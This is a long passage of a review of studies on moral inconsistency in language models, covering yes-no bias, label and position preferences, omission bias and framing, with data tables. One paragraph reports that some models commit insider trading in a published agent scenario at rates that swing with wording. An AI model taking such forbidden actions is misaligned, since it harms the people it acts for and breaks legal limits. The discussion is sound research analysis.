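Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for a verdict on 100 dilemmas, leaving the stories unaltered. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5% overall, including 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. When the researchers sent only the dilemma, with no instructions, and had another model infer a verdict from each free reply, 55% of verdicts changed.

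They conclude that the form of the request matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the test of the request's form used a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts (narrator at fault, other party at fault, everyone at fault, or no one at fault). In the full set, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts change least often. A sample with fewer of them will show more changes whatever the researcher alters.

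Across this sample, 1,715 verdicts moved towards clearing the narrator and 395 moved the other way, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. The balanced sample could also produce part of this tilt. Suppose the models clear the narrator in 70% of all posts, and noise changes equal numbers of verdicts in each direction. A verdict against the narrator is then 70/30, or 2.3, times as likely to change as one in the narrator's favour. A sample with equal numbers of both verdicts would therefore show a ratio of 2.3 to 1 even without bias.

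The open format probably has a bias of its own. The tilt there was nearly 8 to 1, and the share of replies blaming the narrator alone fell to 9.2%, from 38.2% in the original format. Most replies offered sympathy and practical advice, and about a fifth gave no verdict. For the other two formats the ratio is about 3 to 1, close enough to 2.3 that sampling may explain much of the difference. The open format's bias is also the most likely to affect ordinary users, who describe a quarrel without asking for a verdict from a fixed list.

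### Choosing the label instead of the case

A bias can also be mistaken for a set of moral values. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey published in 2018, people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models similar dilemmas and reported in 2024 that most of them preferred to spare people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated his test on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and got nearly identical results.

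They then renamed the two options, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now almost always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always picks "(B)" should show no preferences, since it ignores what the options contain. The preferences appeared because Takemoto's program had not distributed the scenarios evenly between the labels. Where the groups differed in size, choosing "Case 1" favoured the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller one 2,086 times. It also usually favoured pets over people, the old over the young and people of high status over those of low status. A model that answered "Case 1" every time would therefore seem to have all of these preferences.

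When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, one version of the open model OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time and showed almost no preference on most features. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had preferences, but many differed from those Takemoto had reported.

Oh and Demberg also gave the balanced dilemmas to four open models in sixteen versions that varied the labels, the order, the punctuation between sections and similar details. Switching the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of Llama 2's answers, 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's. One combination of new labels and an extra instruction changed 97% of Llama 2's answers, as the model went from mostly choosing "Case 1" to always choosing "(B)". Random guessing would have changed about half, so a rate that high is evidence of bias.

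A preference for a label, like yes–no bias, works the same way in every case, so it is a true bias and not a case-specific wording effect. But models differ in which label they prefer. Llama 2 favoured "Case 1" and OLMo favoured "Case 2".

Content affected the consistency of the largest of the four models, Llama 3.1 70B, more than that of the small ones. Oh and Demberg compared answers to an original prompt and two altered versions, for dilemmas whose options differed in only one feature. The model's three answers to a dilemma were not all the same in 16% of choices between people and pets, 22% of choices between larger and smaller groups, and 70% of choices between men and women. Three coin tosses are not all the same 75% of the time. The model's answers were therefore fairly steady on species and numbers, and close to random on sex. Most people think sex shouldn't decide who lives, so a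 fair person forced to choose between men and women might be no more consistent.

Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld", and that the models they tested cannot reason morally about dilemmas. Their evidence supports the first conclusion, at least for Llama 2 and for any preference that the uneven scenarios could have produced. The second is too strong. It is based partly on the finding that Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all sixteen versions in only 12.6% of cases, but requiring sixteen identical answers is a severe test. If each of fifteen changes independently altered a tenth of the answers, only 21% would stay the same throughout. Oh and Demberg also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and never repeated an identical prompt, so some of the changes may be occasion noise. When one option killed pedestrians and the other harmed no one,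 Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### An unpleasant story before the dilemma

The best evidence for a bias that different models share comes from Shaw and colleagues, who placed irrelevant material before moral questions. They used 30 short stories and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant distractors. For the main test, they read the models' answer probabilities directly and averaged them over both orders of the options, so neither sampling nor a preference for the option in one position can explain the shifts in the models' answers.

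The table shows the average probability of the choice that follows a common moral rule, in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

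A neutral story also produces about two-thirds of Llama's 30-point drop, so most of the drop comes from adding text rather than from the text being unpleasant. For GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, an unpleasant story lowered the probability by one point.

The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability of following the rule in all four models, compared with neutral stories. They did so again on 680 dilemmas where either choice broke some rule. Images had similar but weaker effects in the two models that Shaw and colleagues tested with them. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

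The direction was harder to predict when the models judged other people's behaviour. On 500 everyday acts, the three small models were 4 to 16 points more likely to answer "It's wrong" after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one, but GPT-4.1 was slightly less likely to. On 250 long Reddit posts, Qwen3 4B's probability of blaming the narrator alone was 49% with no story first, 22% after a neutral story and 12% after an unpleasant one, so unpleasant stories didn't simply make the model harsher. The effect of mood on following rules is therefore a shared bias, while the effect of extra text depends on the model and the task.

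### How stable are the underlying preferences?

If models have stable moral preferences, their choices should be consistent with each other even when the options change. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, tested this on 39 models in October 2024. Each model read five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, it chose one of 100 ready-made sets of ratings for the statements. The sets limited how far it could agree with one statement without compromising on another.

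A model contradicts itself if it picks set X when Y is available and later picks Y when X is available, or if its choices form a longer cycle of this kind. The test is related to the transitivity test that Regenwetter and colleagues gave people. Seror compared each model with 1,000 simulated judges choosing at random from the same options, because even a consistent model might not find its preferred set among the 100.

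Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the random judges. About two would have done so by luck, so a few models probably did have an approximate ranking. Seror stresses that every provider had at least one of these seven models, and finds a shared core of moral reasoning. This core may be little more than moderation, since the seven models' ideal ratings all lay between 2.2 and 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 5.

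The awkward format may have caused some of the failures, since several models chose "Option 1" round after round. The successes are also hard to interpret because Seror used the same wording throughout, and a model that passed might have shown a different but equally consistent ranking with another wording.

Tests of newer models, which did vary the wording, give stronger evidence of stability. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded medical ethics cases for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with edits ranging from light to heavy, and ran each version ten times. On average, fewer than 9% of answers differed from the model's usual answer, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the values at stake raised the rate sharply, so the models were not just giving the same answer regardless of the case.

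The paper reports no significant difference between the rewordings and the 3% baseline, but that doesn't rule out case-specific wording effects. Its test compares ranks, and if most cases never flip, a handful that flip completely will hardly affect the ranks.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also found little sensitivity to rewording. Models from five families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten scenarios. The test used few scenarios, so the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

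Models may also identify the same moral considerations when the wording changes. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of a case, and varied the cases in five irrelevant ways. The number of features listed often changed, but their content stayed largely the same. The paper notes that a model producing generic lists would pass this test without any moral sensitivity.

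Setting can matter more than phrasing, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results with different formats suggested. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested how models' preferences among countries changed with the wording of the question and with the context in which the model was deployed. Rewording the question significantly shifted preferences in 10% of comparisons, while changing the context did so in 37%.

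Some recent models still react strongly to wording. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) used a published scenario in which a model can commit insider trading, and varied details such as the phrasing and the software tools' names. The rate of insider trading varied by about 71 percentage points across versions for both DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2. With 300 runs per version, chance alone would move a rate by no more than about six points either way.

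The wording hardly affected the other models in the same test, either because they reject insider trading however the scenario is worded or because they were trained to recognise this particular scenario. In the two models it did affect, the influence of wording is not noise, but a single scenario can't show whether it is a bias or specific to this case.

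## What happens when people and models face the same dilemmas?

Most experiments on moral inconsistency test either people or models, so apparent differences between them may come from the choice of cases or measures. Giving both the same questions reduces this problem. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this in three studies and found two biases in the models that were weaker or absent in people.

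### Helping a roommate

In the first study, several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024 or earlier (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other thirteen set the better outcome against a moral rule, as in whistleblowing and assisted suicide. The researchers asked the models to answer as a participant would or to give advice.

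The models were more altruistic than people in the group dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas they usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This preference can look like respect for rules, because following a rule often means doing nothing, as in Push.

The second study, with 474 people, also tested for yes–no bias by asking about the same choice in opposite ways. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the test with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. In a variant, the call has not started and you are already sitting with her. Comparing answers to the two versions can separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". The table shows how three simple judges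 would answer.

| Situation | Question | Always helps | Always does nothing | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are on the call | Do you leave to help her? | Yes | No | No |
| You are on the call | Do you stay on the call? | No | Yes | No |
| You are with her | Do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| You are with her | Do you stay with her? | Yes | Yes | No |

The judge who always does nothing abandons the roommate in one situation and helps her in the other, whichever question is asked. The judge who always says "no" makes opposite choices in the same situation, depending on the question.

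Most of the models leaned towards "no", but people did not. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier preprint of the same research, names GPT-4o as the exception. The third study repeated the comparison with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to Dolan, the models again showed both biases, but people showed neither.

404 Media reports that, on the Reddit dilemmas, the average difference between the two ways of asking was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. If verdicts are split about evenly overall, squaring this difference gives the share of their variation explained by how the question was asked. That share is about 0.2% for people, 1% for the least affected model and 11% for the most affected. The average framing effect in people explains between 1% and 6% of the variation,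 so by human standards the most affected model had a large bias and the least affected had a small one.

On questions about helping others, the models showed a much stronger omission bias than people did. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

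Huang's formulas for yes–no bias also work here, if we let p₊ be the probability of the altruistic choice when it requires no action (0.9925) and p₋ the probability when it requires action (about 0.5). Then

altruistic stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1 ≈ 0.49

pull of inaction = p₊ − p₋ ≈ 0.49

For people, both numbers are close to zero. The models were biased towards altruism and inaction about equally strongly, so the two biases cancelled out when helping required action and combined when it didn't. A researcher who asked only questions where helping required action would have concluded that models and people were equally altruistic. The bias towards inaction may be stronger than 0.49 suggests, because the altruistic choice could hardly have become more common than 99.25%.

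A preference for inaction is partly defensible in an adviser. Advising a stranger against quitting a job may be reasonable when the model has only one paragraph about that person's life. This defence is weaker when the model must choose between two described outcomes, and it doesn't apply to yes–no bias, because both wordings of the question describe the same situation and choice.

These studies are strong evidence that the models were biased but weak evidence about whether people are noisy. The 4.6 points are a net shift, in which reversals in opposite directions cancel out, so individuals may have reversed their verdicts far more often than that.

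The researchers' fourth study suggests that fine-tuning causes both biases. Huang found that the answer format affected all ten newer models tested, though some were biased toward the affirmative verdict.

### Inaction or the word "no"?

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested omission bias in eight models on many more cases, though without a human sample. They used a language model to write two versions of each dilemma. In the first version of one dilemma, a friend is waiting for your instruction to put down a badly injured deer, and the question is whether you give it. In the second, he will put the deer down unless you intervene, and the question is whether you stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second, so Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias.

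Random answers would produce some of these pairs even without a bias. If a model favours putting down the deer with probability p, whichever version it gets, the chance of "no" to both questions is (1 − p) × p, and the chance of "yes" to both is p × (1 − p). These are equal, so subtracting the second rate from the first removes the effect of chance and leaves any consistent bias towards "yes" or "no".

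| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | +54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | +44.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | +42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | +25.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | +19.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | +15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 |

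Seven of the eight models leaned towards answering "no" twice, most of them far too strongly for chance to explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the other way. Within each family, the larger model leaned less. These models' sensitivity to wording is therefore mostly bias, though the strength of that bias varies greatly between models.

The test can't show that this lean is omission bias, because "no" always means doing nothing. It includes only the first and third questions about the roommate, and the judge who always does nothing gives the same answers to them as the judge who always says "no". Some or all of the lean could be yes–no bias. Lee and colleagues could separate the two biases by also asking "Will you let your friend carry on?", where "yes" would mean doing nothing.

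The rates also apply only to difficult cases. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the 218 dilemmas on which the consistent ones disagreed. The eight models answered "no" to both questions about 30% of the time on these dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the valid ones. Like people's noise, the models' bias was stronger on contested choices.

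### Survey questions and typing errors

If models had learned human biases from human text, their answers should shift in the same direction as people's. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) with opinion surveys, where people's reactions to wording are well known. They took questions from an American survey panel and altered them in five ways that change people's answers. For example, people tend to agree with a statement when a question invites them to, and they treat "forbid" differently from "not allow". The researchers also added three kinds of misspelling that other studies had found not to affect people.

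Nine models answered each question 50 times, across 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. None of the models matched the human pattern on all five alterations, and misspellings significantly shifted the answers of all nine. Models fine-tuned on human ratings generally reacted less to the alterations that affect people, and more to misspellings. When misspellings affected both a raw model and its fine-tuned counterpart, the effect was 81% larger on average in the fine-tuned one. The models were Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and their variants, so the exact pattern may not hold for current models.

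The sensitivity to misspellings that this study found is closer to bias than to arbitrary noise. The study tested whether the average change over all the questions differed from zero, so the misspellings must have shifted answers in a common direction.

One possible reason is that garbled text spreads a model's answers more evenly across the options. In the questions used to test agreement, every kind of misspelling made the three raw Llama 2 models choose answer A less often, by 4 to 13 points. If a model overuses A and misspellings even out its choices, it will choose A less often on average. Random errors near the end of a rating scale can look like a bias for the same reason.

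The raw Llama 2 models probably overused the label A. In the test of "forbid" and "not allow", they shifted by 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction to people. This test's score is the share answering "no" to one version minus the share answering "yes" to the other, and the published example labels "yes" as A and "no" as B. A model that chose A 80% of the time, whatever the question, would score 20 − 80 = −60, and the smallest model scored −60.4. The test of agreement compares how often models chose A in each version, so a constant bias toward A cancels out. In that test, the three models shifted by only 2, −12 and 7 points.

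Much of the apparent difference between the models and people may therefore come from the models' preference for a label, as in Oh and Demberg's reanalysis of the Moral Machine results. This preference is still a bias, but we can learn little from it about how the models interpreted "forbid".

Tjuatja and colleagues took the direction of each human effect from earlier studies instead of asking people the same questions. Their comparison can therefore show that a model shifted in the opposite direction from people, but not that it shifted more than people would have on the same question.

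### Small edits that change the meaning

Models can also make the opposite mistake and give the same verdict when the facts change. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, began with an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. They suspected that the agreement depended on familiar sentences, so they changed a few letters or words in each of 30 scenarios to alter the meaning.

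The table gives the average ratings for six of the scenarios. On this scale, the worst acts scored close to −4 and the best close to +4.

| Original and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed a lift door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 → +1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Stopped his wife leaving home or seeing others → leaving earth or seeing aliens | −3.00 → −0.06 | −3.98 → −3.67 |
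| Paid debts before buying things for themselves → food for their children | +2.56 → −0.32 | +3.70 → +3.81 |
| Broke a wounded fighter's hand to gain information → took his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Copied a classmate's exam answers → notes | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

In the first four scenarios, people's ratings changed by about three points or more, while the model's hardly changed. The model rated shaving a man nearly as harshly as humiliating him. In the last two scenarios, the model's ratings changed slightly more than people's, so it did respond to some small edits.

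Schröder and colleagues explain this by how models learn. A model trained on text should respond similarly to similar strings of words, even if their meanings differ. By the same reasoning, it may respond differently to two dissimilar strings with the same meaning. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues, in which reframing moral scenarios shifted models' judgments more than people's. Models' judgments could therefore change too much when only the wording changes, and too little when a small change in wording changes the facts.

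The explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why changing "broke" to "took" mattered and changing "shame" to "shave" did not. The model may also have treated some edits as typing errors. Silently correcting a user's spelling is usually helpful in a chat assistant, and changing one letter turns "shave" back into "shame", which makes a much more common story about cutting off someone's beard. An experimenter could check this by asking the model to retell the scenario before rating it.

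Giving the same verdict to two different acts is not moral inconsistency, but it makes consistency harder to interpret. A model that missed the difference between shaming and shaving would do very well on a test of irrelevant rewording, so researchers also need cases in which the verdict should change. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did change their answers in such cases in the medical ethics test, so they may not share the failures of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

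Training a model on human answers does not necessarily make it respond as people do. Schröder and colleagues also tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments, and found that its answers to the reworded scenarios still differed notably from people's.

The errors look more like bias than noise, because the model's verdicts stayed close to those it gave the original sentences. The model was too harsh about the mosquito but too approving of the person who paid off debts before buying food for their children, so the bias was not towards harshness or leniency in general.

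### Comparing answers to one wording

Many comparisons between people and models use only one version of each dilemma. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026) gave dilemmas from earlier human studies to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, keeping the original wording, answer options and rating scales. The researchers used the ordinary web interface at default settings, as most users do. If a model refused to answer, they told it to choose one of the options.

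Identical wording gives people and models the same facts, but it may affect them differently. A model strongly biased towards answering "no" could look stricter than people when asked "Do you approve?" and more lenient when asked "Do you oppose?". The researchers also checked for preferences about the position and labels of the options, which addresses part of this problem. Their main comparison can show whether people and models answer a particular wording similarly, but not how sensitive either is to changes in wording.

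The Moral Machine comparison has a similar limitation. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) found that the models' preferences mostly resembled people's but tended to be more extreme. Even without the uneven labelling that Oh and Demberg found, a model could look more extreme because the study compared individual models with a crowd of people. If 80% of people always spare the larger group and 20% never do, the crowd spares it 80% of the time. A model that always sides with the majority spares it 100% of the time, although it is no more rigid than any one person in the crowd.

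Some comparisons find that people and models react similarly. *A moral Turing test* collected answers from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, and reports that the models, like the people, were more willing to sacrifice someone in impersonal cases such as Switch than in personal ones such as Push. The paper calls this a framing effect, but the two cases involve different acts, so treating them differently can be consistent.

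Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. They suggest that models may learn the values and biases reflected in the human text they are trained on. A shared bias fits neither of the two rival hypotheses, because it means people and models make the same systematic error.

### How much do repeated answers vary?

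Schröder and colleagues also report the spread of the ratings, which gives some indication of noise. For copying a classmate's notes, the standard deviation was 2.35 points for people and 0.30 for GPT-4o-mini. For taking a wounded fighter's hand, it was 2.24 for people and 0.44 for the model. The model's ratings varied even less on most of the other scenarios in the table, but many of those averages were close to an end of the scale, where there is little room to vary. The averages for the two acts described here were nearer the middle, which shows that the model's answers could be almost uniform even where the scale allowed disagreement.

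The human figures include lasting disagreements between people as well as occasion noise. In the retest study of sacrificial dilemmas, 26% to 34% of the variation in ratings did not last a week. If the same share applied to these two scenarios, occasion noise alone would have a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.4 points, roughly three to four times the spread of the model's ratings. This estimate is rough because the share comes from different cases, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people were noisier than this model.

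The edited sentences also divided people more than the originals did. The standard deviation of human ratings rose from 1.65 to 2.47 when the wife could no longer leave earth, and from 1.80 to 2.26 when the elder got a shave. The averages for these acts were near zero, but individual opinions varied widely. Some people may have found the sentences absurd, and others may have imagined a sinister story behind them. A researcher would have to ask the same people again to learn how many of those readings were stable.

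None of these comparisons reports such a retest, so none measures people's occasion noise directly. Repeated answers are better documented for models. Huang describes the yes–no bias found by Cheung and colleagues as stable across repeated answers, so it can't be an accident of sampling. Tjuatja and colleagues collected 50 answers per question, enough to estimate how much each model disagrees with itself, although their main test averaged over this variation.

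Tjuatja and colleagues used the repeated answers to examine uncertainty. People are less likely to be swayed by a question's form when they are confident of their opinion. The models didn't follow this pattern. When they were more uncertain to begin with, changes to a question that affect people were still unlikely to shift the models' answers significantly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models, by contrast, changed their verdicts most often when their repeated answers were divided. The two results are compatible because van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted changes in any direction, while Tjuatja and colleagues looked for a consistent shift.

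Models can also disagree with one another even when each model's own answers vary little. Schröder and colleagues found that models responded very differently from one another to the unfamiliar scenarios. A person who asks one model about an unusual problem may get the same answer every time but a different answer from another model.

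## Where do the systematic biases of models come from?

Cheung and colleagues found that most of their models leaned towards "no" even when two questions about the same choice had opposite meanings. This lean has at least three possible causes. The models may be biased towards denying whatever the question asks, towards the word "no" itself, or towards the option printed last, which is "no" in the usual instruction to "answer yes or no".

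Suppose three models have no preference between staying on a call and leaving it to help a roommate. The first is biased toward the word "no", the second toward the option listed last, and the third toward the negative answer, whatever word or letter expresses it. The table shows how each would answer "Do you leave to help her?"

| Instruction | Favours the word "no" | Favours the last option | Favours the negative answer |
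|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | No | No | No |
| Answer no or yes | No | Yes | No |
| Answer A for yes or B for no | Either letter | B, meaning yes to staying put | B |
| Answer A for no or B for yes | Either letter | B, meaning she gets help | A |

All three models answer "no" to the ordinary question, so repeating it a thousand times would not tell them apart. Favouring the negative answer is different from condemning an act, because a model with this bias will answer "no" both when asked whether it approves of a plan and when asked whether it opposes it.

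### How to take a "no" apart

Huang (2026) set out to separate these causes in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, later expanded and retitled *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. The expanded version covers ten models in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the model reasons before it answers. Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas come word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The main results use only 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to discuss the two about a vet.

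Huang first measured each model's position on the dilemmas without using "yes" or "no". The models rated how acceptable a course of action was, in 24 versions of the question. The versions combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), two directions (the high end meant either acceptable or unacceptable), three phrasings, and two courses of action (the one proposed and its alternative). On a common scale from −1 to +1, a dilemma's ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.21 across versions, depending on the configuration. Chance differences between repeats typically accounted for about a tenth of that variation.

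Huang's yes–no questions use either "approve" or "oppose" as the verb and print either answer first, so they can distinguish a bias toward an answer's printed position from a bias toward the word itself. They can't distinguish a bias toward the word "no" from a bias toward the negative answer, because "no" is the negative answer in every question.

To separate those two, Huang replaced the words with arbitrary labels. A model might have to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no. With two verbs, two ways of assigning the letters and two printed orders, there are eight versions of each question. Three comparisons across the eight versions give the three pulls:

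- how often the model gives the affirmative answer, minus how often it gives the negative one
- how often it chooses "A", minus how often it chooses "B"
- how often it chooses the first option, minus how often it chooses the last

The design is balanced so that these biases can be measured separately. A model that always chooses "B" will give the affirmative answer in four of the eight versions and the negative answer in the other four, so its preference for the letter does not affect the first comparison. It will also choose the first option in half of the versions.

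Huang repeated the test with other labels, including digits and plus and minus signs. Each question went to the model in a fresh session at temperature 1.

### Two models with different biases

With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna show how much models can differ in their lean towards affirmative or negative answers. A score of −1 means a model always gives the negative answer, 0 means it has no lean, and +1 means it always gives the affirmative answer.

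| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Yes–no bias with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part due to the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part due to position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Pull of the affirmative answer, with "A" and "B" as labels | +0.04 | +0.42 |

A score of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 said "no" about 95% of the time, although half of the questions asked whether it approved and half whether it opposed. Printing "no" first reduced this to about 74%. When letters replaced the words, the model stopped favouring the negative answer and instead chose "B" about 70% of the time.

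Neutrality can't explain Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no", even though a neutral person neither approves nor opposes. Huang found that when models could answer in their own words, 97.5% of the replies committed to a course of action. GPT-5.4-mini was also close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, yet had almost no pull towards "no". The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with pairs of questions about complementary actions, as in the roommate example, where a person who doesn't leave must stay. Sonnet 4.5's bias in this test was −0.96.

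GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased on the ordinary test, but with "A" and "B" as labels it gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time. It tended to agree both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. Labelling the answers with digits or with plus and minus signs gave similar scores, of +0.38 and +0.39. The model may be biased towards both affirmative answers and the word "no", so that the two biases cancel when "no" expresses the negative answer. If the biases add up, the one towards "no" would have to contribute about −0.45 to the score.

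A weakness of this explanation is that the instructions still used the words "yes" and "no" to define each letter. Luna may therefore have been reacting to the word "yes" in the instructions, even though it never had to write it.

Luna's result also depends on the pair of questions. When the questions used complementary actions instead of "approve" and "oppose", its pull towards the affirmative answer fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, but its ordinary yes–no bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35. A researcher would therefore find Luna nearly free of yes–no bias with the first pair and moderately biased with the second.

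Chance can't account for these differences. Huang later repeated some of the prompts word for word. Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time after two weeks, and Luna did so 85.6% of the time after three to fourteen days. Luna was noisier, but its changes went in both directions and left its average stance almost unchanged.

### A conclusion that changed

The first version of Huang's paper had a longer title, ending "not shifts in moral judgment". It reported that every leading model tested had close to zero preference for the negative or affirmative answer, and that only Claude models had a substantial yes–no bias. On that account, models had coherent moral views, and the bias arose when they had to express those views in a labelled yes-or-no format.

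The expanded study supports this account for Sonnet 4.5 but not for Luna, which favoured the affirmative answer even when the labels were arbitrary. The new title drops the general claim. In the supplement's test with differently worded questions, however, Luna's preference mostly disappeared.

Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no bias, but its low score is weak evidence that it is unbiased. It was close to undecided on only three of the eighteen dilemmas, so its answers had little room to shift. In Huang's statistical model, the low score results from two opposing pulls, one towards "no" and one towards the first option, though this result is tentative because there were so few close cases.

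Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its mixture of biases. We therefore can't expect larger or newer models to be free of biases, and we can't correct for every model's biases by subtracting the same amount.

### Positions and letters in older models

Confusion between different biases had already distorted tests of moral consistency. In *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested twelve models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, on 687 scenarios with a clear answer and 680 without one, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die.

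Their design swaps parts of the answer list. Suppose the list reads "A. I refuse" and then "B. I assist". A researcher can swap only the texts, only the letters, or the two whole lines. A consistent model should choose the same action every time.

A model that always picks the first line will pass the test where only the letters move, because "I refuse" is still at the top. A model that always picks "B" will pass the test where whole lines move, because "B" still stands for "I assist". Each model gets a perfect score on one test of consistency and fails the other two, even though its choices don't depend on the action.

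Llama 2 13B tended to choose "B", and its scores on the unclear scenarios differed by almost 80 percentage points depending on whether the letters or whole lines were swapped. Across the twelve models, average consistency was 84.8% on clear scenarios and 60.7% on unclear ones, where random answers would give 50%. Sampling noise contributed little to the inconsistency, because Zhou and colleagues took the most probable answer or set the temperature to 0.

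The letters caused some of the inconsistency. GPT-3.5's average consistency on the unclear scenarios rose from 53.9% to 71.6% when the researchers removed the letters and asked the model to repeat its preferred option. Larger size also didn't guarantee greater consistency in these older models, since Llama 2 7B was more consistent than Llama 2 70B.

### Does the lean towards "no" appear outside ethics?

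If fine-tuning had made models morally cautious, they might lean towards "no" only on moral questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models lean towards one answer on questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. People tend to agree with survey questions, perhaps because they don't want to contradict someone who seems to have authority. Braun expected models to have learned the same habit from human text.

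Braun asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 each question in several forms. A neutral form offered two options, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void". Other forms asked whether the model agreed, or whether it disagreed, that the clause was valid. Braun concluded that the models lean towards answering "no" in English, whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

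The published counts do not support the conclusion about English. For the question "Do you disagree?", Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen "void". But someone who does *not* disagree that a clause is valid thinks it is valid, so the "no" answers should be compared with "valid". Comparing the answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" avoids this problem. A model with no bias towards "yes" or "no" should say "yes" to exactly one of them, so its percentages of "yes" answers to the two questions should add up to 100.

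| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
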